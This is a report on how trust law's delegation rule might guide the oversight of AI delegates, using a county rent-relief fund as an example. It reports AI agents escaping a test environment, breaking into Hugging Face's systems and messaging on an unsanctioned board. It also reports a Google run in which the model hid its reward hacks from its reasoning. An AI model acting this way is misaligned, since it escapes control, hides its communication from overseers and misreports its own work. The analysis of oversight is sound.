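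Having a person approve every trade may not be an effective safeguard. Family Wealth Report, a trade publication, argues that when an AI system adjusts a portfolio too quickly for genuine review, "the human-in-the-loop becomes a legal fiction". An experiment in medicine suggests that a slower pace may not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against about 85% for those who saw sound advice.

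The study is small and tested doctors rather than trustees, but the doctors were trained and were checking advice in their own field. A family trustee approving forty trades in one sitting is unlikely to do better. The trustee's attention is more useful on the few cases that an automatic check flags, and on matters the check can't cover, such as whether a beneficiary will need cash for university next autumn. The quarterly meeting is still useful for reviewing these.

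### What US regulators require

In the United States, the binding duties on pension fiduciaries, advisers and bank trustees are mostly general ones that predate today's AI. Regulators have written a good deal about AI, but much of it is guidance or has been withdrawn. Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*, reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or "SI", so recent official documents use that name for ordinary software.

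**Pension fiduciaries** remain bound by ERISA's duties of prudence and loyalty. Bloomberg Government's *How Will AI Shock Retirement Plans and Their Fiduciaries?* (2026) says AI's first legal effect is to intensify existing duties rather than create a new one. Plan committees have to be able to explain what a tool does, what risks it brings and why using it was prudent. The article also passes on a warning that if AI writes the minutes of committee meetings, the other side in a lawsuit may obtain them, including any mistakes.

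Investment advisers owe their clients duties of care and loyalty. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed making firms eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in their use of predictive analytics. It withdrew the proposal on 17 June 2025, and any future action would need a new one (*Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, 2025). Palkowski describes the 2023 proposal as if it were still pending.

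Ropes & Gray's *SEC Clears Unfinished Rulemakings from Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists another proposal that the same notice withdrew, a 2022 rule on outsourcing by advisers. It would have required advisers to investigate certain service providers before hiring them and monitor them afterwards, which is close to what section 9 requires of trustees. Its withdrawal probably matters more here, because the rule could have covered an adviser's AI supplier.

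Advisers must still keep written compliance policies and review them every year. According to Troutman's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers*, the Commission's examiners have listed AI among their priorities since 2024, so advisers should expect questions about how they use it.

Bank trustees have the most specific timetable for monitoring. *Fiduciary Activities of National Banks* (2008), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, explains the binding regulation. At least once every calendar year, a bank must review all the assets in each account where it has investment discretion and evaluate whether they are appropriate, individually and together. This is a minimum, and a yearly review is far too infrequent to be the only check on a tool that trades daily.

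Federal guidance on AI itself is less strict. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other banking agencies, covers the testing and monitoring of quantitative models but excludes generative AI and AI agents. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for these. Under that framework, controls may increase with the consequences of a failure, so a simple program that can initiate transactions may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework distinguishes between having a person approve each action and having a person monitor the system and step in if needed, and the choice may depend on how serious and reversible the action is. It creates no enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

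State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. A bank trustee that can't say which version of a model is trading, or who can switch it off, should expect a difficult examination even where no rule mentions AI.

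## The rule as a model for overseeing AI delegates

Many organisations outside trust law also hold money or power for other people's benefit, and they too can delegate decisions to software. For example, a county might use an AI system to decide the 2,000 applications a month to its fund that pays overdue rent for families facing eviction. If section 9 applied to the fund, the county would be in the position of the trustee, the AI system in that of the agent and the families in that of the beneficiaries. As the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work, the county would owe the families a duty to take care in choosing the system, setting its terms and reviewing its decisions.

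The proposals for governing AI delegates discussed below rest mainly on agency law and fiduciary law. This report adds the comparison with section 9.

### What the third party adds

Agency law covers someone (the agent) who acts for someone else (the principal) and under the principal's control. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the American Law Institute's summary of that law, which also includes "third parties with whom the agent interacts". In one of their examples, the third party was a passenger to whom Air Canada's chatbot promised a price that the airline didn't want to offer. A tribunal held the airline liable.

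Agency law therefore protects people who deal with the agent, and it protects the principal against an agent who disobeys. It does much less for the people the principal ought to be helping. If the county tells the system to refuse every application with a missing document and the system does so, the county has no complaint as principal. But section 9 requires the terms of a delegation to fit the purposes of the trust. The county would be at fault because these terms don't fit those purposes, since a family about to lose its home may not have its paperwork in order.

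*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) points out that an AI agent can be faithful to one user and still harm other people, for example by charging some customers unfair prices. The paper leaves open the question of whose interests an AI agent should serve. Trust law answers this question for the cases it covers. The trustee gives the instructions, and the beneficiaries' interests determine whether those instructions were good.

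The comparison works best where the deployer already owes a duty to the people affected, as a hospital or a pension fund does. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants is acting mainly for itself, so a legislature would have to create most of the duty. A person who sends an AI agent to buy their own groceries is both the deployer and the beneficiary, and agency law suits that case better.

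### What the county would have to do

Section 9 requires "reasonable" care, so the county would have to do more as the stakes rise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, lists features of a task that should affect how closely someone oversees it. These include how serious a failure would be, how hard the result is to check and whether anyone can undo it.

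A wrongful refusal by the rent fund does badly on all of these. The family may lose its home, the county can't find the mistake without redoing the case, and a grant next month won't reverse an eviction. A wrongful approval only costs money, some of which the county may recover. The county could therefore let approvals take effect at once but hold each refusal for a week, so that the family can ask a person to review it.

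An auditor would judge the county by its process, as courts judge a trustee, so one bad refusal among 2,000 decisions wouldn't show that the county had been careless. The risk is that the county will keep files to show it was careful without actually being careful, much as trustees under the old nondelegation rule signed off on decisions without carefully reviewing them.

The bar on delegating an entire trusteeship would stop the county from letting the system decide whom the fund is for. The rule that a trustee must sometimes delegate is more unusual when applied to AI. If staff take seven weeks to decide an application and a landlord can evict in four, refusing to use a reliable system that takes a day may be the careless choice. A rule that only restricted AI would not address the harm caused by this delay.

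But the county would need more than the average error rate to make that judgment. The system might make fewer mistakes than staff overall but more about applicants who write poor English. Kolt notes that trustees can have a duty to deal impartially with several beneficiaries. A county with the same duty would have to compare error rates for different groups before switching.

### Whether anyone can monitor an AI delegate

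Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling an agent, may not work well on AI agents. A human manager wants the fee and fears a lawsuit, but software has no money to gain or lose. Programming a system to care about its own resources could make things worse. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who says this would create "the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve". AI agents also often fail because they can't do the task, which a bonus doesn't fix. Enforcement is also difficult because a deployer that depends on a system may find it expensive to switch off.

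These points are a bigger problem for the agent's duty in section 9(b), which relies on the threat of damages, than for the trustee's duties in section 9(a). The threat of a lawsuit can still influence a county and the company that supplied the system, and county officials also answer to voters.

The duty to monitor is harder to apply to AI agents. Kolt says that they are difficult to monitor because they can act at superhuman speed and scale and in ways that people don't expect. Their opacity is partly an old problem, since trustees already use human managers whose reasoning they can't see.

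The number of AI agents is a newer problem. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI then reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. At thirty seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours, or nearly fifteen working weeks, to read them all.

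Other AI systems can do some of this reading, and Kolt considers that promising but dangerous, since the monitors may have the same faults as the systems they watch. AI agents can also create other agents to help them. In agency law, an agent generally needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, except in an emergency. A mandate for an AI delegate should therefore state whether the delegate may create other agents and what limits apply to them.

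Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of a human supervisor's work as planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. They argue that automation itself "reduces what monitoring can feasibly deliver". Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of emails an hour. If its owner approves every reply, the owner might as well do the work, but if the owner looks only at overall patterns, a damaging email may already have gone out.

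Their remedy is to do more of the supervision before the system acts. The deployer writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the system must stop or call a person, then inspects the results and revises the list. For the rent fund, these conditions might be:

- Before refusing an application for a missing document, the system must ask a member of staff to phone the applicant.
- A person decides any case with an eviction date less than ten days away.
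- If refusals rise above 35% of decisions in any week, the system stops issuing them until someone has found out why.

In section 9's terms, this moves effort from reviewing the agent to setting the scope and terms of the delegation. The first two conditions can prevent a wrongful refusal. The third limits the damage but comes too late for families refused earlier that week, which supports the argument that monitoring overall patterns isn't enough.

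Baum and colleagues also explain why written terms matter more for AI than for people. A manager can ask an employee whether they see why a task matters and correct a misunderstanding in conversation. Such a conversation may not change how an AI delegate behaves. Today's language models can answer the manager's question very well, but the county still has to check whether their decisions match the answer.

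### Relying on the delegate's own account

The inspection that Baum and colleagues recommend includes reading the system's own justifications for its choices, but these justifications can be misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

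Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's accompanying safety report. During the run, words about hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise means that 100 hacks became 126, the model's reasoning would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 at the start and about 80 of the 126 at the end. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would have thought that hacking had fallen by a tenth, and one who counted suspicious words would have thought it had fallen by more than half. Meanwhile, unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46.

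This was a small run that didn't lead to a production model, so the figures don't show how often commercial AI systems hide their shortcuts. But they support the view that the penalty caused the silence about hacking, because mentions of it stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

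A deployer can create the same pressure without meaning to. If the county's staff complain about explanations that look bad and the supplier trains the system on those complaints, the explanations may start to look better while the decisions stay the same. The county should ask the supplier about this before choosing a system. It should also use the system's explanations as a starting point for its own checks, since an admission of a problem is useful but an explanation that mentions no problem is weak evidence that there isn't one.

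Trustees have a similar problem with human managers. For years, Bernard Madoff's own firm sent his clients statements showing steady gains. A prudent trustee gets records from someone other than the manager. The county could do the same by having staff re-decide a random sample of applications from the original documents.

Suppose the system wrongly refuses 20 of the 2,000 applications in a month. A random sample of 100 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has about a 96% chance. If the sample included only one, the county would know there was a problem but would still have to look for the other 19 families. The staff checking the sample shouldn't see the system's answer before reaching their own, because the doctors studied by Qazi and colleagues did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

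### Supplying the missing parts of section 9

Section 9 doesn't specify how often "periodically" is. The framework from Tomašev and colleagues helps by matching oversight to the task, with continuous, periodic or event-triggered monitoring. They also adapt the idea of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise, to mean the number of AI agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. A county that finds its reviewer can handle only half the caseload would have to hire another reviewer or delegate less. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for some high-stakes work, checking an AI agent may cost so much that using a human is cheaper.

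Desai and Riedl offer a substitute for the agent's duty to comply with the terms. They treat agency law as a list of harms and look for engineering that prevents them, rather than applying the law directly to software. Much of this engineering already exists in APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. The county's payment system could reject grants above a set amount, just as a broker's system can block trades that break a mandate. Such limits are arguably better than a duty because they prevent the loss instead of compensating for it.

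But like the block on trades, it can't enforce every term, and it wouldn't catch an unfair refusal. For such cases, Desai and Riedl propose training AI systems to follow fiduciary duties such as loyalty, and having them give explanations that help users correct or prevent mistakes. Given Google's result, a deployer would need to check those explanations against other records.

Neither approach gives a family anyone to sue. The fiduciary duties that Marks proposes for deployers come closer to doing so. The duty of loyalty would bar a company from taking kickbacks for its AI adviser's recommendations, and the duty of care would require competence suited to the system's purpose. These duties would cover only what the system had in effect undertaken to do for its users.

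This would supply the missing defendant when a trustee uses a firm's AI adviser. It fits the rent fund less well, because Marks bases the duties on the trust that an AI system builds with its users, and a family whose form is processed by software in the background may not know the system exists. Section 9 doesn't depend on such trust, since a trustee owes care even to a beneficiary who has never heard of the manager.

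The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft congressional bill released in June, takes a similar approach for consumers. It covers AI agents that people authorise to shop, bank or manage accounts for them on large online platforms. Several of its terms resemble section 9. An AI agent would have to act with the "care, skill, and diligence" of an ordinarily prudent person, follow the user's directions and keep real-time records. It couldn't pass its authority to another system without the user's specific permission, and the second system would have the same duties. A contract could not waive these requirements.

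But the draft places these duties on the AI agent, which it defines as software. The company behind the agent has to take "reasonable measures" to ensure compliance, and the Federal Trade Commission could penalise or deregister it for a pattern of violations. One ruinous purchase might not be a pattern, and the company might have taken reasonable measures. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the version introduced on 21 July, now before the Senate Commerce Committee, doesn't address who bears the loss when an AI agent acts without authority. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) has the Commission propose ways to prevent harm from agents' mistakes, but mentions only harm to businesses and the government.

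This gap affects whether a deployer should get the release from liability in section 9(c). Baum and colleagues would hold the person who set the system's limits responsible for the outcome even without fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. They mean moral responsibility, such as a duty to explain, and not necessarily liability for damages, so a careful county could owe every wrongly refused family an explanation but no money.

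For the rent fund, an explanation alone seems too little. Releasing the county from liability makes sense if a solvent supplier owes the families a duty in its place. Without such a supplier, the county should compensate them even if it was careful. If 20 families a month wrongly lose grants averaging $1,500, compensating them costs $30,000 a month, plus any losses from evictions. Langbein's worry about trustees applies here too, since a county that has to guarantee the system's decisions may go back to its seven-week queue. But the county can bear the loss more easily than a family facing eviction, because it can offset the $30,000 with what it saves on staff.
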